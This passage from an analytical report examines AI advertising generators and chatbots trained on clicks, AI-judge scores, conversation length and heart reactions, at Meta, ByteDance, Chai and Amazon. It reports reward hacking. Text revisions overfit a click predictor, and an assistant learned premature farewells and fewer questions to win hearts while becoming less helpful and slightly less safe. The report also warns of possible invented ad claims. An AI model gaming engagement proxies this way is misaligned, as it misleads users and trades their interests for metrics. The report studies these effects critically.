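The predictor's other top choices were not much better. Three of its first ten beat the human average, whereas ten random choices would include four or five that did. Its first ten included none of the six texts that beat the best human one.

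Lee and colleagues argue that the predictor should be judged on whether a longer list contains winners. Its top 30 texts contained five of the six winners. But a random selection of 30 texts would contain at least five winners about 22 percent of the time, so this is modest evidence that the predictor can rank texts.

The live test may understate the predictor's value because the predictor had already screened the AI-revised texts. The drafts it scored lowest never reached the public, and they may have been much worse. Researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a school admissions test using only the students who got in. To measure the predictor's contribution, Lee and colleagues would have needed to include some unscreened drafts in the live test.

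### Overfitting to a click predictor

A generator can keep revising a text to raise the predictor's score. Before the live tests, Lee and colleagues checked how far this could go. They trained two predictors on separate sets of past experiments from many advertisers. One guided the generator through up to three rounds of revision, and the other only scored the results.

| Rounds of revision | Gain on the guiding model | Gain on the independent model | Independent gain as a win rate over the first drafts |
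|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

The last column converts the average gain into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. After one revision, the median text scored higher on the independent model than 91 percent of the first drafts. The next two rounds of revision undid more than half of the average gain.

The guiding model's score stayed roughly level over the three rounds, so an engineer watching only that score would have had little reason to worry. Lee and colleagues conclude that the extra revisions were overfitting, exploiting features peculiar to the guiding model instead of features that attract readers in general. They therefore limited the live system to one round.

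Showing the generator a ranking and asking for something better was enough to cause overfitting by the second round, even though the generator never changed during these revisions. AdLlama's text, by contrast, became repetitive during reinforcement learning, which alters the model.

A second predictor is an easy safeguard to add, and Jiang and colleagues used one too. It works because two models trained on different data are unlikely to have all the same quirks. But both of these models were trained on engagement data. If exaggerated subject lines did well in the past experiments, both would give exaggerated text higher scores. Comparing their scores can therefore reveal that a text is unlikely to attract readers, but not that it attracts them by misleading them.

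The independent model is also only a stand-in for live readers. Lee and colleagues did not send the second- and third-round texts to real people, and they report the average gains without margins of error. The decline is more convincing because it is fairly large and continues over two rounds, but the best number of revisions could well differ for another generator or advertiser.

### Truth, satisfaction and purchases

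Neither study's main results cover whether the texts were true, whether people were glad they had clicked, or how satisfied the recipients were. In their appendix, Jiang and colleagues mention that the AI-written examples for the imitation model contained more invented details (hallucinations). They kept those examples because they were also more creative, and added human-written ones to improve quality.

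Training on clicks could make invented details more common even if every advertisement in the records was honest. Suppose that shops with free delivery say so, and that their advertisements get more clicks. The reward model may then learn to score text higher if it mentions free delivery. Its input includes the wording but not the shop's terms, so the generator could get a higher score by adding the offer to an advertisement for a shop that charges for delivery. The shop's owner would probably spot the mistake if they read the suggestion carefully. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether this happened, and it would not show up in a click-through rate.

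Lee and colleagues do not report purchases, which they say arrive later and are noisier for individual versions. A 45.1 percent increase in opens would bring no additional sales if the people who opened the email were 31 percent less likely to buy. AdLlama's 6.7 percent increase in clicks would bring none if the people who clicked were just over 6 percent less likely to buy. People drawn in by curiosity may well be less interested in the product, so at least the smaller fall is easy to imagine.

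Clicks and sales could plausibly rise together, since advertisers pay for their campaigns and many would notice if a tool brought them visitors who never bought anything. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta credited improvements to the models that choose which advertisement each person receives with 8.3 percent more clicks on Facebook and 15.7 percent more conversions, such as purchases. These models don't write the advertisements, but the figures show that clicks can rise without attracting less interested customers.

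The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports another Meta figure, from a study of more than a million campaigns in April 2026. Each dollar of advertising brought in an average of $4.13 in sales, 25 percent more than in 2022. The study relies on randomized experiments, which are better than counting every sale that follows a click. But the increase covers everything Meta has changed since 2022, including how it picks an audience, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI-written text.

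Even good sales figures would show only whether the advertising worked for the advertiser. A sale to someone who believed a false claim counts the same as a sale to someone who got what they wanted. Refunds, complaints and repeat purchases would better help distinguish the two, but neither study reports them. A later section covers experiments with simulated customers that tested for deception directly.

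### How much of the work Meta automates

AdLlama's test ended in April 2024, and Meta's tools have since spread widely. In July 2026, Meta reported that 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI ad-creation tools. According to PPC Land, the figure had been 8 million for the first quarter and 4 million a few months before that. Using a tool can mean anything from accepting a rewritten sentence to generating a whole image, so these figures indicate how many businesses use the tools more than how much of their ad creation is automated.

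In June 2026, Meta began offering selected advertisers a workspace that reports which of their advertisements are doing well, generates new ones on that basis and tests them. According to Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026), Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". Unlike AdLlama, the workspace uses the results of each round to inform the next. Meta has not said whether it also uses the results to retrain the underlying model or only includes them in the model's instructions.

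An AI model may also evaluate some of the output. On the July call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company's new image model can analyze images, improve its own work and produce better variations from an advertiser's input. He didn't explain how the model decides which images are better. ByteDance has published more detail about its system for TikTok, which combines click data with an AI judge.

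Zuckerberg wants to automate most of the process. Marketing Dive reported that on Meta's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, he described a future in which marketers supply their objectives and financial details, and Meta's systems handle everything from creating the ad to choosing its audience. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) describes a similar role for advertisers, who would manage the process and provide product catalogs and brand materials instead of writing the content.

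The products available in late 2026 still leave much of the work to people. In October, Meta was testing features that give advertisers insights into their creative work and better conversational guidance from its AI tools (Hutchinson, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, 2026). That month it also presented Ads Creative Studio, in which marketers make different versions of a video by changing its length, sound, captions or final scene (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026). According to PPC Land, Meta has been testing an approval process that lets an advertiser's team comment on AI changes inside the tool.

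Advertiser approval has already failed at least once. PPC Land reports that Meta automatically enrolled REI, a US outdoor retailer, in a tool that alters images with AI. An ad with a distorted bicycle then ran on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge. In 2024, advertisers had to select each AdLlama text before it could run, but a default setting removed that check for REI's images.

Approving advertisements will also get harder as they become more personal. PPC Land describes a change to Meta's sales campaigns, planned for summer 2026, in which AI uses a product's title, price, description and availability to assemble the best-performing advertisement for each viewer in real time. Advertisers can check the product data beforehand, but nobody can read every combination before customers see it.

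## TikTok's video advertisements, scored by click data and an AI judge

ByteDance's AgenticGen makes video advertisements for TikTok and trains on two scores at once, one from a model that predicts clicks and one from an AI judge. It is the closest published match to a feedback loop steered by both. AdLlama learned only from clicks, so it couldn't show what happens when click data and an AI judge rank advertisements differently.

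### From product details to finished video

The generator is a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images and video. It receives a product's name, description and selling points, the advertiser's existing videos and pictures, and records of how well those performed.

It then picks one or more creative strategies from a catalog of more than a dozen written by ByteDance's advertising experts. Some strategies edit an existing video lightly, for example by changing the music or strengthening the closing appeal to buy. Others cut and reorder clips from several sources, or generate new footage from a script that imitates videos already doing well on TikTok. Fixed rules block choices that can't work, such as replacing the background music in a clip where someone is singing.

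Next, the generator turns the strategies into a draft, which can include a script, an order of clips, on-screen text and instructions for the production tools. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 and its editing software CapCut then turn the draft into a video. TikTok has since added the latest Seedance model to Symphony, its set of AI tools for advertisers (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools*).

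Bu and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate the choices and drafts of one about 30 times larger, using only examples that passed automatic checks of format and rules. This version could produce valid advertisements, but its training included no information about which ones people would click on.

### Twelve videos for each product

TikTok's advertising system normally controls how often each video is shown, so a high click-through rate may partly reflect good placement. To reduce this bias, Bu and colleagues reserved some traffic for testing. For each product, they showed 12 generated videos at random and counted a video's result only after it had been shown at least 1,000 times. They then used the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates as a training pair.

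Displaying the videos at random keeps placement from biasing their click rates, but chance still affects the results. Suppose all 12 videos have a true click rate of 2 percent and are shown 1,000 times each. Each should get 20 clicks, but by chance alone the top video would get about 27 and the bottom one about 13. If the true rates typically vary by 0.15 percentage points around 2 percent, the recorded winner is the better video in a little over three-quarters of pairs. The remaining labels are wrong, as many of AdLlama's probably were.

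### The click model

One month of testing produced a million pairs. Bu and colleagues trained the click model on them with the Bradley-Terry formula and held back 10,000 pairs to test it. The model picked the winner 60.85 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for AdLlama's reward model on text. A version that labeled each video as good or bad on its own scored 52.92 percent.

The click model uses the sound, storyline and sales wording as well as the pictures. With video features alone, its accuracy was 56.55 percent, and adding sound raised it to 58.43 percent. Bu and colleagues noticed that videos did better when the cuts matched the beat of the music. Matching the beat may well make an advertisement more pleasant to watch, but it is unrelated to the quality of the product.

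They attribute the moderate accuracy partly to missing information about viewers. TikTok's ordinary click predictors use what each person has watched and bought, while this model is given only the video and the product. This probably explains only part of the shortfall, because both videos in a pair went to random samples of the same audience, so differences between individual viewers should mostly average out. Mislabeled pairs likely lower the accuracy too.

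### The judge and its three annotators

Bu and colleagues added the judge because a video with many clicks can still contain visual glitches or clickbait. ByteDance's experts wrote criteria for the script, the footage, the decoration (such as stickers and captions) and the sound. For each of these, the judge considers five qualities: a style native to TikTok, ability to grab attention, logical coherence, consistency with the product, and aesthetic harmony.

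These five criteria describe a well-made advertisement. Consistency with the product comes closest to truthfulness, but none of the five measures whether the video helps a viewer decide if the product is worth buying. The attention-grabbing criterion is also very close to what the click model already rewards.

Bu and colleagues trained the judge on 9,000 pairs of videos and tested it on another 1,000, using only pairs on which all three annotators agreed. They discarded the rest because the two videos in such pairs are often about equally good and the choice comes down to personal taste. Dropping these pairs gives the judge cleaner examples but also makes the test easier. During the generator's training, the judge has to compare every pair of videos, including close ones on which the annotators would have disagreed.

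Before it was trained on these labels, the judge model agreed with the annotators on only 55.4 percent of pairs. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) also reports weak agreement between untrained AI judges and human panels when ranking marketing ideas, with correlations typically at 0.35 or less.

### Why the judge can't predict clicks

| | Agrees with annotators | Picks the video with more clicks |
|---|---|---|
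| Judge before training | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| Judge after training | 69.5% | 53.3% |
| Click model | not reported | 60.85% |

Training on human labels made the judge much better at predicting human labels but only slightly better at predicting clicks. With 10,000 test pairs, its 53.3 percent accuracy on clicks is clearly above chance, but its margin over chance is less than a third of the click model's.

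These figures suggest that quality and clicks are only loosely connected among the videos AgenticGen makes. They don't show that the two conflict, because the judge would score below 50 percent if good videos tended to lose. Bu and colleagues suspect that most of the videos already meet a basic standard, and that the remaining differences in clicks come from varied tastes and the advertising system. This is plausible, since a badly garbled video would probably lose on both quality and clicks, but few pairs may contain one.

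Part of the gap also comes from the judge's own mistakes. If the judge matches the annotators 69.5 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to clicks, the annotators would have picked the click winner in about 58 percent of pairs. This estimate is rough because the two test sets contain different videos. If it holds, the annotators would be not far behind the click model at picking click winners, and the link between quality and clicks would be stronger than 53.3 percent suggests. Asking the annotators to compare videos with known click results would show whether this is right, but Bu and colleagues report no such test.

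Any link may also come mostly from the attention-grabbing criterion. Separate scores for the five qualities would show whether coherent and accurate videos get more clicks or only attention-grabbing ones do.

### Combining the two scores

Bu and colleagues trained the generator in two stages. They first used direct preference optimization on 50,000 pairs of strategy choices and 50,000 pairs of drafts, holding back a tenth for testing. To separate the effect of strategy from that of drafting, they varied one and kept the other fixed.

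They then used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator writes eight drafts for the same product, the production tools turn them into videos, and training makes the drafts that beat the group's average more likely. Each draft's reward is

0.6 × click model's score + 0.4 × judge's score

with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judge's score for a video is the share of the other seven that it beats in direct comparisons. A draft that the tools can't execute gets zero.

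The rescaling can give the click model more influence than its weight alone would. If it applies to each group of eight separately, the video with the highest click score gets a total score of at least 0.6 and the one with the lowest gets at most 0.4, so the judge can never reverse their order. This holds even when their click scores are close. A lead of 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula means a 52.5 percent chance of winning, but if it is the widest gap in the group, rescaling turns it into a full point.

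The reinforcement learning for choosing strategies uses click data, not the judge's scores. Half the reward comes from each strategy's average click-through rate across all products, and half from how closely the chosen set matches the most-clicked set for the same product. If the most-clicked set was new music, a new opening and stickers, then choosing new music, a new opening and a discount banner would score 0.5 for the match, because the two sets share two of four distinct strategies.

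The average across products could be misleading. The generator may use light editing mainly for products that already have strong videos, and light editing would then score higher because the original footage was strong. The half of the reward based on a single product avoids this problem.

### What each reward changed

Bu and colleagues also trained versions of the generator that each used only one of the two scores. They compared each version's videos with videos that the initial imitation model made for the same products. The table shows how often the newer video won.

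| Training | Wins on the click model | Wins on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 54.18% | 49.48% |
| Then clicks only | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| Then judge only | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| Then both, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Training on one score did little to improve the other, as expected given the weak link between the judge's scores and clicks. Training on the judge's score alone removed most of the click advantage the generator had gained from the preference pairs.

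Combining the two signals seems worthwhile. Compared with training on clicks alone, it lowers the click model's score by about half a point and raises the judge's by about four. Many videos apparently differ in quality without differing much in predicted clicks, so the generator can improve one without reducing the other much.

But these win rates come from the same models that supplied the rewards. A generator that had learned to exploit a quirk in the click model would do just as well in the first column as one whose videos had become more attractive. A second click model trained on different data, like the one Lee and colleagues used at Meta, could have exposed such overfitting, and new human comparisons could have done the same for the judge. The table shows that the generator learned to raise whichever score it was trained on, but not how much of the increase came from better videos.

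The generator, the click model and the judge all come from Alibaba's Qwen family, but self-preference probably matters little here because the judge compares only videos drafted by Qwen models.

### Live results on TikTok

Live tests offer evidence that doesn't depend on either scoring model. Bu and colleagues ran two comparisons on TikTok.

| | Click-through rate | Conversion rate | Advertiser value |
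|---|---|---|---|
| Initial AgenticGen, compared with the older system | +3.48% | +2.30% | +9.83% |
| Fully trained AgenticGen, compared with the initial version | +2.72% | +2.63% | +9.61% |

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a purchase or another result the advertiser wants. Advertiser value is the number of conversions multiplied by the amount the advertiser bid for each. In the older system, people set most of the options by hand.

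Clicks and conversions per click both rose, even though the feedback consisted mainly of click rates. This is encouraging, because if the trained generator had only learned to bait people into clicking, the extra visitors should have been less likely to buy.

Those two gains account for only a 5.4 percent increase in advertiser value. The remaining 4 percent or so must come from differences in bids or in the number of showings. Bu and colleagues think that products with high bids often come with better source material for the generator. If so, the system helps advertisers with strong footage more than it helps those who most need a new video.

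The paper doesn't give the size or length of the tests or any margins of error, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are. The tests ran in the reserved traffic, where ads are shown at random, and the gains could be different under TikTok's normal ranking. The live results cover only the fully trained version, so they don't show whether including the judge raised or lowered clicks.

None of the results come from asking viewers. Bu and colleagues don't say whether people found the videos honest, hid or reported them, returned what they bought, or enjoyed TikTok less.

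Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that competes with TikTok, has reported similar gains from a different mix of rewards. *MAPS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which writes a personalized advertisement for each viewer. The script-writing model first learned from human-written scripts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing rule-based checks (30 percent of the reward), suiting the viewer's tastes (40 percent) and portraying the product accurately (30 percent). An AI judge scored the last two, and its instructions covered exaggerated or misleading claims.

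That reward did not include clicks. After each advertisement runs, another AI model examines signals such as playing time, likes and purchases, then revises the script or the viewer's profile. In a live test against a system that chose from ready-made advertisements, the click-through rate rose by 2.87 percent, the conversion rate by 2.74 percent and revenue per user by 9.85 percent.

A generator can evidently be penalized for exaggeration and still attract more clicks than the system it replaces. But MAPS, unlike that system, could make new videos for each person, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy score. Wang and colleagues also don't report viewers' opinions.

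### The people still involved

Human judgment enters AgenticGen mainly through the experts' criteria, the annotators' labels and the weight of 0.6. The experts also wrote the catalog of strategies. All of this work comes before the generator's final training. Bu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.6 or report results for other weights, although the weight determines how much quality the system will give up for clicks.

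They also don't describe anyone approving the finished videos, which go directly from production to viewers in the testing traffic. An approval step might catch problems like those reported with a different TikTok tool. According to Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads*, the game publisher Finji said that TikTok had used AI to alter its advertisements without permission, and that one showed a character in a racist and sexualized way. Finji had switched off the AI options it knew about, and learned of the altered advertisements only when followers sent screenshots.

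TikTok at first found no evidence of AI-generated material, then stopped disputing the complaint. It said the campaign had used a format meant to improve advertisers' results. An image like that might well draw clicks, which would count as a success in the click data. The publisher and its fans noticed the change because they cared about the character, though the judge in AgenticGen might also detect that she no longer matched the product.

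### How frozen judgment ages

The annotators compared videos that AgenticGen made before training changed the generator, which will keep changing if ByteDance repeats the process. The 69.5 percent agreement is for the annotated videos and may not hold for those the generator has since learned to make.

Through overoptimization, the generator might find a style that the judge overrates because nothing like it appeared among the 9,000 training pairs. TikTok might also change, and the judge would then keep rewarding a style that the annotators considered native to the platform in 2026, even if it looked dated a year later.

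Kuaishou has found both kinds of ageing in a related task, checking whether advertisements break its rules. In *AdDriftBench*, Song, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on advertisements from before October 2024 and saw its accuracy decline over the following months. Advertisers were altering their videos to get past the checks, for example by moving a forbidden clip into a small window inside another video. Kuaishou also changed its rules. For example, it banned suggestive condom advertisements that it had once allowed, so old labels that marked them as acceptable became wrong.

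Training a generator can have an effect similar to those advertisers' evasion, though without any intent, because training strengthens whatever gets a high score. The comparison is limited because breaking a rule is more clear-cut than poor quality. Song and colleagues also found no such steady decline in large general-purpose models given written rules, and the best of these, from the Qwen family, did better in the last two months tested than in the first. A judge that relies on broad knowledge may therefore lose accuracy more slowly than one that has memorized a particular set of examples. AgenticGen's judge is between the two, since it is a general model further trained on one batch of labels.

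Click data is much easier to renew than human labels. Every new group of 12 videos produces a fresh pair without extra work, whereas every new human label requires three people to watch two videos. A company that renewed only the click model would, over time, be combining current click data with an outdated measure of quality, still weighted 0.6 to 0.4. If better videos also carry more clickbait, as in Immorlica and colleagues' model, an old judge may detect the quality but miss the clickbait.

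Checking for this would not be very expensive. Annotators could compare 1,000 new pairs from the trained generator, as they did for the original test. If the judge's agreement with them fell well below 69.5 percent, the company would know it needed new labels.

### A judge that people keep updating

Amazon has tested a way to renew human judgment in a system that writes search advertisements. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to accept or reject each text, alongside fixed rules that banned words such as "discounts". Because the judge filters the output and doesn't train the generator, the generator has less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses.

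On 150,000 texts, the judge and rules agreed with human reviewers 89.57 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for AgenticGen. But the reviewers had accepted 97.21 percent of the texts, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. The automated checks missed 55 percent of the texts that people rejected and rejected many that people accepted.

To update the judge, people first review a sample of advertisements. In one example, they would check those for 1,000 keywords out of 20 million a day. A more capable AI model compares their decisions with the judge's, looks for the causes of disagreement and rewrites the judge's instructions. The cycle repeats until agreement reaches a target or stops improving, and an expert checks the final version before Amazon uses it.

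Liu and colleagues simulated this process with old annotations. The judge's accuracy rose from 68.4 to 72.7 percent when people reviewed the cases it was least certain about. When they reviewed a deliberately varied sample instead, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent. Accuracy also depended on the score a text needed to pass. In one test, it was 51.7 percent with a cutoff proposed by the AI and 66.7 to 71.3 percent with three cutoffs suggested by experts.

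## Chatbots trained on conversation length and heart reactions

Chatbots can be trained on how users react to each reply. Chai Research, which runs an app for entertaining chat, trained on whether users wrote back, left or asked for a different answer. Meta trained its Meta AI assistant on heart reactions, which favor nearly the opposite behavior to Chai's measures.

### How Chai turned chat logs into labels

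On Chai's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging by using labels taken from chat logs instead of hiring people to rate them. Annotators cost money, and Chai Research argues on its blog that their ratings would also be inaccurate, because it is harder to tell whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct.

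- Continuation: a reply counts as good if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. If that number is two and a conversation has ten replies, the first eight are good and the last two are bad.
- No retry: the app has a button that asks for a different reply. A reply counts as bad if the user pressed it.
- Stars: the app asks users to rate about 5 percent of replies from one to four stars.

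A small reward model learned to predict one or more of these labels from the recent conversation and the reply. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, does not change the chatbot. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 percent, but Irvine and colleagues kept to four because generating more takes time and money. In a separate test, each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3 percent.

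Labels like these are almost free. According to the blog, 70 million replies a day produced about 14 million retries and 6 million conversation endings. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice as much as a tenfold increase in the model's size.

The continuation label is noisy because people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as their bus arriving. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that length. Unless the researchers removed these conversations, the last replies were counted as failures even though the user had run out of messages. This noise should mostly cancel out over millions of conversations, but the label is also consistently biased against good replies that naturally end a conversation, such as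 one that settles a question or wishes a tired person good night.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues compared the labels in a 30-day test on groups of about 10,000 new users. One group had no reward model, and three others each had a reward model trained on a different label. Retention here means the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention |
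|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Continue and not retry | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have stayed for a month, about 13 would have stayed when the best reward model was used.

Its summary also says conversations became up to 70 percent longer. But the largest increase in the paper's experiments is 54 percent, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot. In that comparison, adding the reward model to the original chatbot lengthened conversations by 37 percent.

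On its blog, Chai calls retention its "north star" and treats conversation length as a quick substitute, because a retention test takes a month. The table gives some reason to doubt this substitute, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. A company looking only at length would have chosen that model. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the last two may be due to chance.

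One explanation is that a retry is closer to a judgment of quality. A user who retries has read the reply and rejected it, whereas a user who keeps talking may be enjoying the conversation or just finding it hard to stop. This would fit Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between staying on a platform and choosing to return to it. But retries fell by about 8 percent in all three groups, including the one whose reward model was trained only on continuation, so better replies can't easily explain the whole difference.

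Star ratings, the only label that recorded users' explicit opinions, helped least. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, so the top rating carried little information. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent.

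The figures for conversation length exclude every conversation of more than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent (about 6,400) had more than 500, and 0.1 percent had more than 5,000. Excluding long conversations is statistically reasonable because a few very long ones can distort an average. But it also leaves out the conversations of more than 500 messages, which anyone worried about compulsive use would want to examine first.

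Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back. They didn't ask users whether the extra time was welcome, and they didn't measure loneliness, sleep or spending. They also don't describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones, so it is unclear what kept people talking.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed the chat logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. This is only a correlation, since a user who is falling for a chatbot would probably keep talking anyway. But a reward model trained on whether users keep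 talking learns from correlations, so it would score such messages highly whether or not they caused the extra length.

### Chai after 2023

Chai kept the method and built on it. According to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), the company frequently retrains its chatbot on recent conversations and can use ratings and suggested replies to update the reward model. People at the company also periodically review conversations for quality and safety, but they don't score the replies used in training.

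In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three small chatbots take turns at random within the same conversation, each with a reward model choosing its replies. Each chatbot alone was less engaging than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, but the mixture held users' attention for longer than GPT-3.5 and brought more of them back. Lu and colleagues concede that retention may not match what they care about. As an alternative, they use the average time users spend, reasoning that high-quality conversations keep people engaged for longer. Retention and time spent would also rise if the chatbots had become harder to stop using.

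Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, gave a more recent account in early 2025 in Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. By then the app generated 16 replies to each message. Beauchamp described a simple reward model that predicts whether the user will respond, and said a reply unlikely to get a response isn't worth sending.

The company had also started asking users directly which replies they preferred. Outside developers submit chatbots, users pick the better of two replies, and about 5,000 replies are enough to rank a new chatbot. This takes about three hours, while a retention test takes 30 days. People therefore judge each new chatbot directly, but mostly on how entertaining it is. Beauchamp said that any language model could become 20 percent funnier to users by learning to swear, and asked whether gains like that were superficial.

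Chai Research still states its aims in business terms. Its *AI Post Training* lists a talk on training "optimizing for user retention", and its *Applied Research* names monetization and engagement as the metrics better AI should raise.

### Hearts at Meta AI

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train the assistant. They argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. A heart comes from the person who received the reply, and its meaning is clearer than a click's.

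Hearts are also very rare, appearing on about one reply in a thousand. Most good replies don't get one, so a missing heart is almost no evidence about quality. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a model to predict which replies would receive one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the reply with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time.

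The two replies in such a comparison usually come from different conversations, so a model can do well by recognizing conversations in which people tend to give hearts, without learning much about which reply deserves one. The researchers tested for this problem on a public dataset of annotators' preferences and found that training on unrelated single replies instead of matched pairs lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. But those annotators had compared two answers to the same question, which users don't do before tapping a heart.

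Meta combined the heart model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on comparisons by annotators. The assistant therefore still learned from human judgment, but only from judgments collected beforehand. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They then gave each version to a separate group of users, and each group sent at least a million prompts.

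| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise is clearly more than chance. The smaller rise has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many.

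Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the scores are on that formula's usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means that a typical answer from the most heart-trained version would beat one from the first version about 44 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the middle version. The losses are noticeable but not disastrous, and the researchers considered the middle version a good balance.

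The replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed about the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

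People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The heart model learned this association, and the assistant then learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one published example, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and the high-scoring reply says that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the version trained most heavily on hearts answers several lines of gibberish in a row with a farewell.

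Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. When one user said their day was going badly, the original ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. The version with the higher heart score offered a list of resources instead. A question at the end of a reply keeps the conversation going, and users rarely leave hearts partway through.

The farewells were an inefficient way to collect hearts. Per million replies, the version trained most heavily on hearts received about 280 more hearts than the original and produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye". If those replies attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 21 of the extra 280. Other warm closings, such as "take care", may have added some, but most of the gain probably came from the friendlier tone. A company could perhaps keep much of that gain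 without the farewells.

The training design helps explain why nothing stopped the premature goodbyes. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. For each prompt assigned to the heart model, the system generated four replies and learned from the one with the highest heart score. The only penalty that could apply to an unhelpful, premature goodbye on these prompts was a general one for drifting too far from the original model. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a farewell to someone who is really leaving.

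The heart model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot declines a request. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety model to correct the bias, which it did only partly. In the middle version, safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points, while unnecessary refusals fell from 14.9 to 13.8 percent. Both changes would be expected if the assistant had become slightly less willing to refuse requests of any kind.

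Han and colleagues noticed the farewells by reading replies and then counted them. They point out that this doesn't scale, and that a reward defined by users is harder to interpret than one based on written guidelines. In the live test, hearts increased with each increase in weight, so choosing a version by hearts alone would have meant choosing the one that said goodbye most.

### Meta's case for hearts

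Han and colleagues support their choice of signal with a comparison of ten versions of the assistant, made before the heart training. The average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts during live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even the low end could help a company reject new versions that users are likely to dislike before anyone tries them.

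None of those ten versions had been trained to raise the heart score, and overoptimization begins when training targets the measure. The later test gives some idea of the effect of such training. The average predicted score rose by 18 percent in the middle version and 33 percent in the most heart-trained one, while the actual rises were 9.7 and 28 percent. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the predictor seems to have stayed fairly accurate. That didn't keep the assistant from becoming less helpful, since predicting hearts accurately doesn't guard against faults that have no effect on them.

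The other finding is that hearts are linked to retention. Han and colleagues found that when the share of replies with a heart on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in their second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5 percent higher. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already like a product are more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. Giving them more cheerful replies might not change their opinion of the product or whether they return.

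Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect here would be tiny. The most successful version raised the share of replies with a heart from 0.1 to 0.128 percent, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. At the rate Han and colleagues found, this would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02 percent. Among users with an even chance of coming back, that is roughly one extra person in 19,000. The researchers report no retention figures from the live test, and they list retention and trust among the signals to explore next.

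### Staying and leaving

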